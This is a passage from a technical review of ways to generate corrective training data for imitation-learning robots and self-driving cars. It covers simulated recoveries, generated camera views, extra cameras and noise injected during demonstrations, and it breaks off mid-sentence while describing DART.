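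Motion planning can also improve the joins between segments, as an alternative to shortening them. SkillGen, an earlier extension of MimicGen, takes this approach. It beat MinInter on six of the 12 task versions for which both have results, including the hardest assembly task, where it scored 42% against MinInter's 15%.

### Recoveries that have passed a physics check

*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PGDG, a system that, unlike MimicGen and MinInter, deliberately generates mistakes. PGDG starts from one human demonstration of a task for a two-armed robot, such as flipping a large cardboard box, and first uses MimicGen's formula to make versions with the box in other positions.

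For each version, PGDG describes the whole movement by a small number of control points, varies them at random and runs every variant in the simulator from start to finish. It keeps the variants that complete the task, then measures how far each one strayed. The distance of a state $s$ from the demonstration is

$$d(s)=\min_j\|\psi(s)-\psi(s^E_j)\|_2,$$

where $s^E_j$ are the demonstrated states and $\psi$ selects the quantities that matter for the task. Variants that stay very close to the demonstration teach little, and those that stray furthest are at the edge of what the robot can recover from. PGDG favors the ones in between, removes near-duplicates and centers the next round of random variation on what remains. It does this for five rounds.

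Like the deliberate swerves that Pomerleau rejected, these movements teach the policy to leave the path. PGDG only partly addresses this. At the states furthest from the demonstration, it searches for a better short sequence of actions, then resumes the old plan and checks whether the whole task still succeeds. But the states on the way there mostly keep their original labels.

Dai and colleagues compared PGDG with data that had only the new box positions, using the same randomized conditions for both. They trained ACT, the action-chunking policy, and fine-tuned GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA. The table gives success rates in simulation for ACT, over 40 episodes, and for GR00T.

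| Task | ACT, new positions only | ACT, PGDG | GR00T, new positions only | GR00T, PGDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate box (roll) | 45% | 78% | 45% | 72.5% |
| Rotate box (pitch) | 38% | 93% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Rotate box (yaw) | 70% | 97% | 65% | 87.5% |
| Pass a bar | 68% | 90% | 35% | 70% |

On a real robot, success at the pitch task rose from 35% to 82%. Both datasets covered new starting positions, so these results are fairly direct evidence that such coverage does not teach a policy to recover. However, PGDG's movements have all passed a physics check, so some of the gain may come from better demonstrations, even where they contain no recovery. The pitch flip takes less than half a second, and a path that has only been moved to a new position keeps its old timing, so a hand that arrives a few millimetres out of place can miss the moment of contact.

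Without the step that removes near-duplicates, PGDG's success rate fell on all four tasks, and enlarging the dataset did not reliably raise it. PGDG also searches only around the original demonstration, so if that demonstration uses a poor strategy, the generated data will contain variations of that strategy.

### Working backwards from a demonstrated state

Building a simulator for every task takes a lot of work. *CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, needs only the demonstrations. It trains a neural network to predict how each action changes the state, then uses the network to find corrective labels. The true dynamics are $s_{t+1}=s_t+f(s_t,a_t)$, and $\hat f$ is the network's estimate of $f$.

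The obvious procedure would be to pick an off-trajectory state and look for an action that leads back. CCIL instead picks the action and looks for a state in which it would be right. In one version, the software adds a small random change $\Delta$ to the expert's action $a^*_t$ and solves

$$s^G+\hat f(s^G,\,a^*_t+\Delta)=s^*_{t+1}$$

for the unknown state $s^G$. The pair $(s^G, a^*_t+\Delta)$ becomes a training example. Suppose a cart at position 5.0 moves by 1.0, to 6.0, and each action is simply the distance moved. With $\Delta=0.2$, the equation gives $s^G=4.8$, so the policy learns that a cart lagging slightly behind should take a slightly longer step. Another version keeps the expert's action unchanged and looks for a different state from which it leads to $s^*_t$, the state where the expert used it.

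Since the network has seen only expert data, its predictions for $s^G$ are extrapolations. Ke and colleagues limit the error by assuming that the dynamics are locally *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a small change in the state can change the effect of an action by at most a constant times as much. They also penalize the network during training if its own predictions change too quickly. Let the constants be $K_1$ for the true dynamics and $K_2$ for the network, and let $\varepsilon$ be the network's error at the recorded state $s^*$. For the version that keeps the expert's action,

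$$\|f(s^G,a^*)-\hat f(s^G,a^*)\|\le\varepsilon+(K_1+K_2)\,\|s^G-s^*\|.$$

This is because the error is $\varepsilon$ at $s^*$ and can grow between $s^*$ and $s^G$. The true effect can change by at most $K_1$ times the distance between the two states and the predicted effect by at most $K_2$ times that distance, in opposite directions in the worst case. Changing the action adds a similar term proportional to $\|\Delta\|$. CCIL rejects any $s^G$ that is too far from the recorded state.

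Contact breaks the assumption because no constant bounds how sharply the next state can change. If a robot's foot is just above the ground, lowering it slightly can change the next state abruptly. In a test on a simulated pendulum, CCIL helped less when the pendulum bounced off invisible walls at certain angles.

The bound can also be checked on the ordinary pendulum, because its true dynamics are known. The labels missed their target states by 0.024 on average, within the bound of about 0.066. But by the same calculation, the generated states were only 0.005 from the recorded ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an average label leaves the pendulum further from the demonstration than it started, so a label can satisfy the bound without correcting much.

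The policies still improved. With noise added to sensors and motors, CCIL raised the score of behavior cloning on a simulated walker from 1,923 to 3,538. Adding noise to the states and keeping the old actions, as in the chopsticks study, gave 2,893. On the four-legged Ant, that simpler method scored higher than CCIL, at 3,777 against 3,338. Ke and colleagues counted CCIL as the best method on 10 of 14 tasks, all of which were in simulation and none of which used camera images.

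### Generated views from a camera on the hand

When a camera is mounted on the robot's hand, the two move together, so an image taken from 3 centimetres to the left shows what the robot would see if its hand were 3 centimetres off the recorded trajectory. The action label for that image can be computed from the camera positions. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) generates such images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Given a recorded image and a camera displacement, typically of a few centimetres, the model produces the view from the new position.

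The label for a generated view is the movement from its position to a target position on the recorded path. If the target is the next recorded position, some labels point the wrong way. Suppose the expert's hand moves forward 1 centimetre per step, and the generated view is 2 centimetres ahead of the current position. The next recorded position is then 1 centimetre behind the generated view, so the label moves the hand away from the object. Zhang and colleagues aim three steps ahead, which in this example gives a forward movement of 1 centimetre. On held-out demonstrations, prediction error fell as they moved the target further ahead, and levelled off at about three steps.

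Tests on a real robot arm used 10 trials per setting in most experiments. Given 24 demonstrations of pushing an apple to a target, behavior cloning succeeded in 30% of trials, and the policy also trained on generated views succeeded in 100%. With eight demonstrations the figures were 20% and 80%, though the diffusion model had also learned from 36 recordings of a person moving the gripper at random. Success at hanging a shirt on a rack rose from 20% to 90%. The method also helped with a much larger dataset of 1,447 demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, collected in 30 locations. In a new laboratory, the policy succeeded in 4 of 25 trials without the generated views and in 16 of 25 with them.

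For the apple task, the augmented policy's median error on held-out demonstrations was 0.328 radians, against 0.355 for behavior cloning. This small improvement on the expert's states would not have predicted the rise in success rate from 30% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a neural radiance field, which reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from many photographs, but it reached only 50% on the apple task. The method assumes that nothing in the scene moves, and the gripper was pushing the apple. The diffusion model handles moving objects, but its labels still rely on the robot being able to recover, which is impossible when, for example, coffee beans have spilled and no hand movement can return them to the cup.

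### Views from reconstructed streets

Driving recordings allow a fuller reconstruction, because a car has several cameras and often a laser scanner. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds recorded streets with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged colored blobs and can render it from new positions. The road and each vehicle are separate pieces, so software can also move the other cars. A simple traffic model makes them respond to the car being trained, which isn't possible when only shifting a photograph.

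The software first drives the car away from the human's path, by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres lengthwise, with a change of heading of at most 20 degrees. It then generates a path onwards from there. The training label is this onward path, so the policy does not learn to imitate the departure. SimScale has two ways of making the path:

- It can search the human drivers' recorded paths for the one that best fits the car's current speed and would bring it closest to where the human driver ended up.
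- It can run a rule-based planner that has the exact positions of all vehicles, and that need not return to the human's path at all.

SimScale discards paths that break traffic rules or that a car could not physically follow. The planner's paths passed these filters more often and yielded 237,000 scenes, compared with 147,000 from the search. Tian and colleagues found that the planner's more exploratory driving made the simulated data more effective, even though that driving looks less human. A corrective label evidently doesn't have to lead back to the demonstrated path if there is another safe way forward.

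He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, do something similar with a single camera. Their data is about 50 hours of video from delivery robots that people steered remotely along sidewalks. A network estimates the distance of every pixel, which turns each video into a cloud of colored points, and the software renders that cloud from a path that bends away from the recorded one and comes back. The sideways shift at frame $\tau$ is

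$$\alpha\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{T_h+T}\right),$$

where $T_h=16$ is the number of past frames that the policy sees, $T=40$ the number of future frames it has to predict, and $\alpha$ the largest shift.

The timing of this bend looks questionable. At five frames per second, the shift peaks at frame 28, 2.4 seconds after the present moment. If $\alpha$ is 1 metre, the robot is now 78 centimetres off its path, and the label takes it out to 1 metre before bringing it back. The robot gets no closer to the path than it is now for nearly 5 seconds. A robot that keeps replanning and carries out only the start of each prediction would mostly learn the outward part. A bend that peaked at the present moment would avoid this problem.

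He and colleagues' tests on recordings would not reveal this. Adding the corrective data reduced the error two seconds ahead from 1.95 to 1.35 metres on a set of perturbed recordings. But if the reference paths in that set come from the same formula, a low error shows only that the policy has learned the formula. On ordinary recordings, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.70 metres.

The real trials are more encouraging. On routes of 20 to 400 metres, the full system reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 70% for CityWalker, an existing navigation model retrained on the same recordings. It avoided pedestrians 76% of the time, compared with 29% for CityWalker, and on the 400-metre route people had to intervene 4 times rather than 11. But the system also has a new network design, so we can't tell from these trials how much the corrective data contributed.

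### Rolling the policy forward in a learned world model

In all of these methods, the engineers or their software choose which mistakes the robot makes. A *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation develops under given actions, lets the policy make its own mistakes during training. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues used one for driving (*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

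One network compresses what the camera records into a *latent state*, a list of 512 numbers. The policy uses the latent state to choose a steering and acceleration command. The world model then predicts the next latent state, rather than predicting an image directly, from that command and what came before. In training, the system sometimes continues from this prediction instead of the recording, so the policy has to act in a situation it partly caused.

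The training program compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the expert's actual next image, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then works out how each earlier command should have changed to bring the two states closer, and adjusts the policy accordingly, without computing a separate corrective label. The policy also learns to match the expert's commands in the ordinary way. After training, the car drives without the world model.

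In the driving simulator CARLA, the policy completed 80% of routes without a crash. A version with the same camera network, but without the world model and its random sampling, completed 30%. In one illustrated example, the researchers repeatedly forced the steering 30 degrees to one side for 0.3 seconds. The behavior-cloning car hit a guardrail on the second disturbance, while the car with the world model finished the route.

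The approach has two built-in limits. Each training clip lasts 1.2 seconds, so the policy practices only the beginning of a drift. And the world model learns from expert driving, so its predictions about bad driving are extrapolations, as are the policy's own actions in those situations. Popov and colleagues argue that similar situations have similar latent states, which should make the extrapolation reasonable near the expert's path. They also trained a version on 450 hours of real driving and reported that it recovered well from a quarter-second control delay, but this test was also in a simulator.

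### Three errors between simulation and reality

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a model and the real world. For corrective data, it helps to divide the gap into three errors, since each has a different remedy.

A **dynamics error** means that an action has a different effect in the model than in reality. PGDG's policies usually failed on the real robot because the box slipped. Real cardboard gives way under pressure and its edges round off, but the simulator treated the box as rigid. Dai and colleagues had varied the box's weight and friction in simulation, which prepares a policy for uncertainty about those quantities, but changing them does not make a rigid box bend. Success at the pitch task was 93% in simulation and 82% in reality, though with 40 runs each, the difference could be due to chance. On all four tasks, the policies trained with recoveries still did better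 on hardware than those trained without them, so practice at recovering may also help with errors that the simulator did not model.

An **appearance error** is a difference between the generated observation and what the real sensor would record. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures it almost in isolation, using a miniature car and a simulated copy of its track. A policy trained on real images drove in the simulator with an average route error of 28.0 centimetres. When a network first translated the simulator's images to look like the real camera's, the error fell to 13.1 centimetres. The track and physics were the same, so the difference must come from the images. The translation network needed 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images. PGDG avoids part of the problem by using depth images, which contain no color or lighting.

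A **label error**, such as the backward-pointing labels in the apple task or the late bend on the sidewalk, would remain even if the physics and images were perfect. SimScale's planner carries another risk because it has the exact position of every vehicle. If it brakes for a car hidden behind a truck, the label is sensible, but the policy can't learn the reason for it from the images, however well they are rendered.

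Real recordings have accurate physics and real images but few off-trajectory states, so engineers often train on both real and simulated data. The miniature car's training data combined 41 real driving sessions with 96 simulated laps, and the simulated laps supplied about 70% of the frames. In SimScale, a larger test, Tian and colleagues kept about 100,000 real scenes fixed and added more and more simulated ones, and driving scores kept rising. The largest gains over training on real data alone were 8.6 points on navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes, and 2.9 points on navtest, a broader benchmark.

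Part of the larger gain on navhard may come from the policy's familiarity with the rendering. The benchmark's second stage consists of 4,164 scenes rendered with Gaussian splatting, the same technique that produced SimScale's training images. The scenes in navtest are all real, so the 2.9-point gain there is better evidence that the benefit carries over to real images. But navtest scores planned paths from recorded situations, so it doesn't test recovery.

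## Extra cameras and other collection hardware

The most direct way to get an accurate image from half a metre left of the car's path is to mount a second camera there. The expert drives down the middle of the lane as usual, while the side camera records roughly the view from a car that had drifted left. The image is real, so it has no smeared edges or rendering errors, but engineers still have to compute its steering label.

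### Three cameras on one car

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known system of this kind, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a neural network that steers a full-sized car using one front camera. For data collection, the car had three cameras behind its windshield, and a computer recorded their video along with the driver's steering. The steering command is $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, so the command for driving straight is zero.

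The left and right cameras supply two off-center views. For other sideways shifts and all changes of heading, the software warps the image from the nearest camera. It draws the size of each shift or change of heading from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice that of human drivers.

The label for each altered view is a steering command that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds. The paper gives no formula. The rule resembles Pomerleau's pure-pursuit labels, except that it also requires the right heading, which a single arc generally can't produce. In the earlier example, the car is half a metre off center at 15 metres per second. The arc of 900-metre radius brings it to the center line after two seconds, but at an angle of about 2 degrees to the line, so later commands have to straighten it.

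By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames per second and included extra frames from curves to counter the bias towards driving straight. At that rate, 72 hours gives at most 2.6 million moments, each recorded from three positions without extra driving.

Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator that warps recorded video to follow the network's steering. If the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane center, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. Each intervention costs six seconds, the assumed time for a person to take over, re-center the car and restart the system:

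$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6\times\text{number of interventions}}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right)\times100\%$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give 90%. The road tests measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It was about 98% on a typical drive in New Jersey, and the car also covered 10 miles of highway with no interventions. If a real takeover also lasts six seconds, 98% means one every five minutes. There was no comparison with a network trained without the side cameras, so these results don't show how much the cameras contributed.

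An early failure in the same project, later called PilotNet, is more informative. Before they had a car that a computer could steer, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues tried a network on a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). The robot drove a few tens of metres, then drifted off the path. They suspected that the network had learned to recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing the wrong way. When they added rotated images with matching steering corrections, the robot stayed on the path.

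Cameras mounted side by side and facing forward cannot supply those rotated views, but rotation is easier to compute than a sideways shift. A sideways shift moves near objects more than far ones in the image, so a real camera helps most with shifts.

### What the flat-ground warp gets wrong

To compute a sideways shift, the software needs the distance to the object at each pixel. NVIDIA's warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely distant.

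Consider a camera at height $H$ above the road, with focal length $f$ in pixels. A point at height $h$ and distance $Z$ appears $f(H-h)/Z$ pixels below the horizon. If the camera moves sideways by $d$, the point should move $fd/Z$ pixels across the image. The warp assumes that the point is on the ground, and a ground point that far below the horizon would be at distance

$$Z'=\frac{fH}{f(H-h)/Z}=\frac{Z}{1-h/H}.$$

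The warp therefore moves the point by

$$\frac{fd}{Z'}=\frac{fd}{Z}\left(1-\frac{h}{H}\right),$$

which is only the fraction $1-h/H$ of the correct shift. With the camera at 1.4 metres, a point on a parked car 0.7 metres above the road moves half as far as it should. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the camera moves half a metre and a lamp post stands 10 metres ahead. The foot of the post moves 50 pixels, which is correct. A point 0.7 metres up moves 25 pixels, and everything from 1.4 metres upwards stays where it was, so the lower part of the post appears to lean.

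The error in a warped image is proportional to the distance between the real camera and the desired viewpoint. To produce a view from 0.4 metres left of centre, the software must warp the central camera's image by 0.4 metres. With a second camera half a metre to the left, it can warp that camera's image by only 0.1 metres, which cuts the error to a quarter. A side camera also records surfaces hidden from the central one, such as the far side of a parked car, which warping cannot recover.

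### A network that steered by the distortion

In 2016 the DAVE-2 team thought these distortions did little harm to training. In 2019 the distortions caused a serious failure in PilotNet, whose simulator scores kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator made its images with the same kind of warp as the training software. The team got a hint of the cause when recordings of lane changes ended up in the simulator tests by accident, and networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly.

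The networks had learned to use the distortion. In both training and simulation, it grew as the viewpoint moved away from the human driver's path, so a network could follow that path by steering to make the distortion disappear. This cue was absent on real roads. Pomerleau's network had learned to steer by smeared pixels in much the same way, but this time the simulator had the same flaw as the training data, so exploiting it also worked in simulation.

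Bojarski and colleagues tested whether a network's position in the lane depends on where the person drove. A person drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network then drove both recordings in the simulator. A network that steers by the road should take the same position both times. If the person was 0.6 metres off center in each direction and the network drove 0.3 metres off center in the same directions, its score is 50%. Many of their networks scored above 50%.

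Side cameras make the distortion less useful as a cue. Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart and training needs a view from 0.3 metres to the left. The software can warp the central image 0.3 metres left, the left image 0.2 metres right or the right image 0.8 metres left. The correct action is the same in each case, but the distortion differs. PilotNet's software therefore later chose among the cameras at random. This is somewhat less accurate than the 2016 practice of always using the nearest camera, but it makes the errors more varied.

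Bojarski and colleagues, however, attribute the fix to new labels. The training target had been the human driver's path, so an image warped by 0.3 metres always came with a label that moved the car back 0.3 metres. They replaced that path with the center of the lane, which people marked by hand. Drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres around the center, so the size of the warp no longer determined the size of the correction. Scores on the test fell below 5%, and the networks drove very well on real roads.

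By then, PilotNet output a path instead of a steering command, and a separate controller followed that path. The same steering angle can lead to different paths depending on the car and the slope of the road. In 2020, using one camera, PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres on highways between takeovers, up from about 10 in early versions. This improvement also reflects far more training data, sharper images of the distant road and a better controller.

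### A hiker's viewing direction as the label

Extra cameras can also point in different directions, an arrangement that Tampuu and colleagues list among the remedies for covariate shift. Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, used it to teach a small drone to follow paths through woods. A hiker wore three cameras on a helmet and kept looking along the trail. One camera pointed straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to the left and right, according to *Autonomous Trail Following using a Pre-trained Deep Neural Network* by Hoveidar-Sefid and Jenkin. Images from the central camera got the label "go straight", those from the left camera "turn right" and those from the right camera "turn left".

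In NCCR Robotics' *Drones learn to follow forest trails in search of lost people* (2016), the direction of a hiker's gaze served as the steering label, so nobody had to fly a drone through the trees to collect data. Eight hours of video, or more than 20,000 images, were enough to train the network. On a trail it had not seen before, the network chose the right direction 85% of the time, compared with 82% for people given the same task.

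Unlike an ordinary held-out test, this one included images from the two helmet cameras that pointed away from the trail, so it measures part of what recovery requires. But the network only classified the hiker's pictures, which doesn't show that a drone can stay on the trail. Giusti and colleagues described their flight results as preliminary.

Hoveidar-Sefid and Jenkin later built a wheeled robot along similar lines. Their network for gravel paths classified 99.1% of test images correctly, but the robot needed human help on gravel an average of 1.4 times per 20 metres. On asphalt, where classification accuracy was 99.9%, the robot never needed help. They noted that its tires performed poorly on gravel, which more camera views would not have fixed.

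### Adding the sideways position

The direction labels also leave out the drone's sideways position on the trail. If a drone flies parallel to the trail but close to its edge, the network steers it straight ahead, and eventually it hits a branch. In *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues (2017) collected the missing position data by mounting three forward-facing cameras, half a metre apart, on a Segway and driving it along the middle of several trails. Their network, TrailNet, learned direction from the hiker's images and sideways position from the new ones.

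The three cameras each had a 120-degree field of view, and the network needed only 60 degrees, so the software could cut out windows aimed left, straight ahead and right from each camera. This gave nine combinations of position and heading at each moment, all from real pixels. The team used only the straight-ahead window from each camera, since they already had the hiker's data for heading.

TrailNet's labels are positions and headings, and a simple rule turns its estimates into a movement:

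$$\alpha=10^\circ\,(p^{\text{dir}}_{\text{right}}-p^{\text{dir}}_{\text{left}})+10^\circ\,(p^{\text{off}}_{\text{right}}-p^{\text{off}}_{\text{left}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle by which the drone turns left, and each $p$ is the network's probability that the drone is facing (dir) or displaced (off) to that side. If the network gives an 80% probability to the drone being right of center and 20% to it being centered, the second term adds a left turn of 8 degrees. TrailNet's engineers could change the strength of the correction by editing one number, whereas changing DAVE-2's two-second return would require relabelling the data and retraining the network, because the return is part of every label.

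Smolyanskiy and colleagues tested five networks on the same 250-metre trail. The table shows each network's accuracy on the hiker's images and the share of flight time in which nobody had to take over to prevent a collision.

| Network | Estimates | Parameters | Accuracy | Flight time without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giusti and colleagues | direction | 0.6 million | 79% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | direction and offset | 10 million | 92% | 88% |
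| Small AlexNet | direction and offset | 28 million | 81% | 97% |
| SqueezeNet | direction and offset | 1.2 million | 86% | 98% |
| TrailNet | direction and offset | 10 million | 84% | 100% |

ResNet-18 was the most accurate network but the second worst in flight, possibly in part because it was overconfident. An early version of the team's own network gave 90 to 99% probability to a single answer, usually "straight", and turned too late. The team changed the training loss for TrailNet and SqueezeNet to discourage overconfidence.

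TrailNet's 20-point lead over the direction-only network can't all be due to the offset cameras, because TrailNet is also larger and has the new loss. But the small AlexNet reached 97% with the old loss, and SqueezeNet reached 98% with only twice as many parameters as the direction-only network. So a high score required neither a large network nor the new loss.

The team also tested recovery by turning the drone off course for two seconds at three points along a straight trail. TrailNet quickly brought it back each time. Giusti and colleagues' network was slow to recover, and a direction-only ResNet-18 hardly corrected at all. Overconfidence probably played a part in that last result. Missing offset labels can't fully explain it, because the disturbance was a rotation, which direction labels cover, so the network should at least have turned parallel to the trail again.

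### A second camera that moves at random

In a simulator, engineers can put a camera anywhere without building a mount. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, did this in CARLA, using a program with full knowledge of the traffic as the expert. At every recorded step, they randomly shifted a second camera up to 1 metre to either side and rotated it up to 5 degrees. They used the displaced image half the time in training.

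The label is the expert's original path along the lane center, measured from the displaced camera. It isn't a realistic recovery, since the path runs beside the car instead of starting from it. But the controller steers towards a point on the path about 3 metres ahead. For a car 1 metre off center, that point is about 18 degrees to one side, so the controller turns the car back towards the lane center.

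Jaeger and colleagues ran the cleanest test of an extra camera among these studies, training the same network with and without the displaced images. In towns that the network had not seen, the displaced images reduced collisions with static objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. In CARLA these objects stand only outside the lanes, so the drop is good evidence of better lane keeping. The overall driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 43 to 49, but this gain is less certain because scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. On a second benchmark, set in the training towns, the score rose from 57 to 66 and collisions with static objects fell from 0.19 to 0.07 per kilometre.

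These policies also received target points, which are map positions in the lane center about 30 metres apart. A policy that gets lost tends to steer for the nearest one, which gives it another way to recover. An earlier version received only commands such as "turn right". The second camera raised that version's driving score from 32 to 35, well within the variation between runs, and the car still completed only about 55% of its route. It also left the route about once per kilometre with or without the displaced images. This version's older network design may have contributed to these results. In this benchmark, a car leaves the route when it takes a wrong turn or ends up more than 30 metres from the lane, and images from a metre off center don't teach it what to do there.

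### Handheld grippers

Side cameras are harder to use on robot arms than on cars. If engineers fixed a second camera 3 centimetres to the left of the one on a robot's wrist, its images would show the gripper's fingers 3 centimetres too far right. If the hand had actually drifted, the wrist camera would have moved with it, and the fingers would appear in their usual place. Engineers can crop a car's hood out of the images, but a robot arm's policy often needs the fingers in view. This is one reason to generate the displaced views instead, as Zhang and colleagues did.

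Special collection hardware for robot arms is mostly designed to let people record demonstrations in many homes and offices without taking a robot there, rather than to cover the states an imitating policy will reach. In a common design, a person does the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it. Software reconstructs the gripper's movement to provide the action labels.

Such a device changes the cost of a demonstration but doesn't by itself change which states the expert visits. A skilled person reaches for a cup smoothly whether holding a handheld gripper or operating a robot remotely. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on cup-and-saucer demonstrations collected with handheld grippers, and it did far better when the training data also included generated off-trajectory views. The demonstrations covered a wide variety of rooms and cups but apparently included too few small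 errors.

A person can also use a handheld gripper to record recoveries on purpose, for example by starting with the gripper in the wrong place. Unlike images from a side camera, these recordings include real contact. If the gripper knocks the cup, the cup moves, and the label is the movement the person made in response. But the person has to guess which mistakes the robot will make. If they also act out the mistake, someone has to remove that part of the recording, just as Pomerleau would have had to with deliberate swerves. Force-feedback devices that let a person correct a robot while its policy is running avoid the guesswork, but they are a way of querying the expert.

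### What an extra camera cannot record

Mounted cameras cover a fixed range. Those behind a windshield can't be much more than 0.7 metres from the car's center line. Software has to warp the image to produce views from further out, and the errors grow with distance. If there are cameras at only three positions, the software also has to fill in every view between them.

The side camera moves exactly as the expert's car does, so its video shows a car driving steadily half a metre off center, parallel to the lane. A car making an error is usually moving sideways. This makes little difference for a policy that uses single images, but one that uses several past frames can distinguish the two. The recordings also contain no examples of approaching a bend too fast, because every camera travels at the expert's speed.

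Other road users respond to the car's real position. If the car had been half a metre further left, an oncoming driver might have moved over or a cyclist might have braked, but the side camera records them reacting to a car in the middle of its lane. This hardly matters in light traffic, but on a narrow street the camera may record a scene that a car in the shifted position could never encounter.

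Small mounting errors can spoil the labels. If a camera points 1 degree off, a road 30 metres away appears about half a metre out of place, as much as the intended displacement. NVIDIA's team first used consumer cameras held on the hood by suction cups, but soon moved them to a roof rack for more consistent calibration. The team synchronized the cameras by filming a clock on a phone. To check the software that corrected for camera position, they moved a camera between two known places, warped one image to match the other and subtracted the two, which left almost nothing if the warp was correct.

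The equipment can be cheap, as with the hiker's helmet and the one-metre bar, and the expert spends no extra time. NVIDIA later ran a fleet of cars with 12 cameras, 3 laser scanners and 8 radars each, but those sensors also served many other driving functions. The bigger restriction is that engineers must install the extra cameras before recording. For an existing archive of single-camera video, such as the 50 hours from sidewalk delivery robots, they must compute the missing views instead.

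## Disturbing the expert during demonstrations

Noise injection produces swerves like the ones Pomerleau rejected, but it doesn't teach the policy to leave the road. Software adds a disturbance to the driver's steering command before it reaches the wheels. The training data pairs each image with the driver's own command, so it includes the driver's corrections but not the disturbances.

An artificial disturbance still puts the machine in real states. The camera moves, other drivers respond to the car's actual position, and a cup knocked over by a disturbed robot arm falls. Adding noise to recorded states, as in the chopsticks study, changes only numbers in a dataset. The corrective labels are also real, because an expert chooses them on the spot. Unlike in DAgger, the learner never controls the machine during data collection, but engineers have to choose disturbances that resemble the errors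 the learner will make.

### A steering disturbance in CARLA

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), Codevilla, Müller and colleagues trained a network to drive from camera images and follow commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". They recorded with three cameras, as NVIDIA had, but found the resulting policies too fragile. So they added noise to the steering during about 12 minutes of their 2 hours of driving in CARLA. The noise was triangular, rising steadily and then falling, to imitate a gradual drift. In their example, the car drifts right for about a second, and the driver then takes about a second and a half to bring it back.

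They also trained a one-fifth-scale truck on 2 hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area. The table compares networks trained with and without the noisy driving.

| Measure | With noisy driving | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated routes completed, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Simulated routes completed, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Distance between infractions, new town | 1.18 km | 0.54 km |
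| Interventions per run, model truck | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| Intersections missed, model truck | 0% | 24.4% |

The simulated results come from 50 routes in each town, and the truck results are averages of three runs. Both networks had the side cameras, so the noisy driving must have supplied something the cameras did not.

### An example with one number

A system whose state is a single number shows what the noise adds. Let $x$ be the distance from where the system should be and $u$ the action, with

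$$x'=1.2x+u,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Without any action, the error grows by 20% per step. The expert uses $u=-0.7x$, which gives $x'=0.5x$, so the error halves at every step. A demonstration that starts at $x=0.01$ is within 0.00001 of zero after ten steps and stays there.

The learner has to find the *gain*, the number that multiplies $x$. Any gain between $-0.2$ and $-2.2$ would shrink the error. Suppose it learns $-0.1$. On the demonstration, its action differs from the expert's by $0.6x$, which starts at 0.006 and soon falls almost to zero, so it scores very well on held-out data. But when the learner acts on its own, $x'=1.1x$, so over 50 steps the error grows by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx117$, from 0.01 to more than 1.

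The first step would be enough to work out the gain if the recordings were perfect, but real recordings contain errors. If each recorded action is off by a random amount with standard deviation 0.05, the gain estimated from 50 undisturbed steps has a standard error of about 4, which makes the estimate useless.

Suppose software now adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the expert's actions. The state no longer settles at zero, and its variance $v$ levels off where $v=0.25v+\sigma^2$, which gives $v\approx1.33\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and the same imperfect recording, 50 steps are now enough to estimate the gain to within about 0.06, and every value in that range keeps the system safely stable.

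The example also shows why Codevilla and colleagues trained only on the driver's own signal. Suppose the disturbance is a steady push $d$. The system settles at $x=2d$, where the expert's action is $-1.4d=-0.7x$, which has the right gain. The command that reaches the machine is $-1.4d+d=-0.4d=-0.2x$. A policy trained on this command would hold the system where it is instead of bringing it back.

### Matching the noise to the learner's errors

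A robot with many joints can go wrong in many directions, and noise in the wrong ones wastes the expert's effort. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise by measuring the learner's errors. Their algorithm, Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, works in rounds:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and engineers train a policy on them.
2. Software compares the policy's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations and computes the size and direction of the errors.
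3. The expert gives more demonstrations with noise of that shape, and engineers retrain the policy on all the data.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, where

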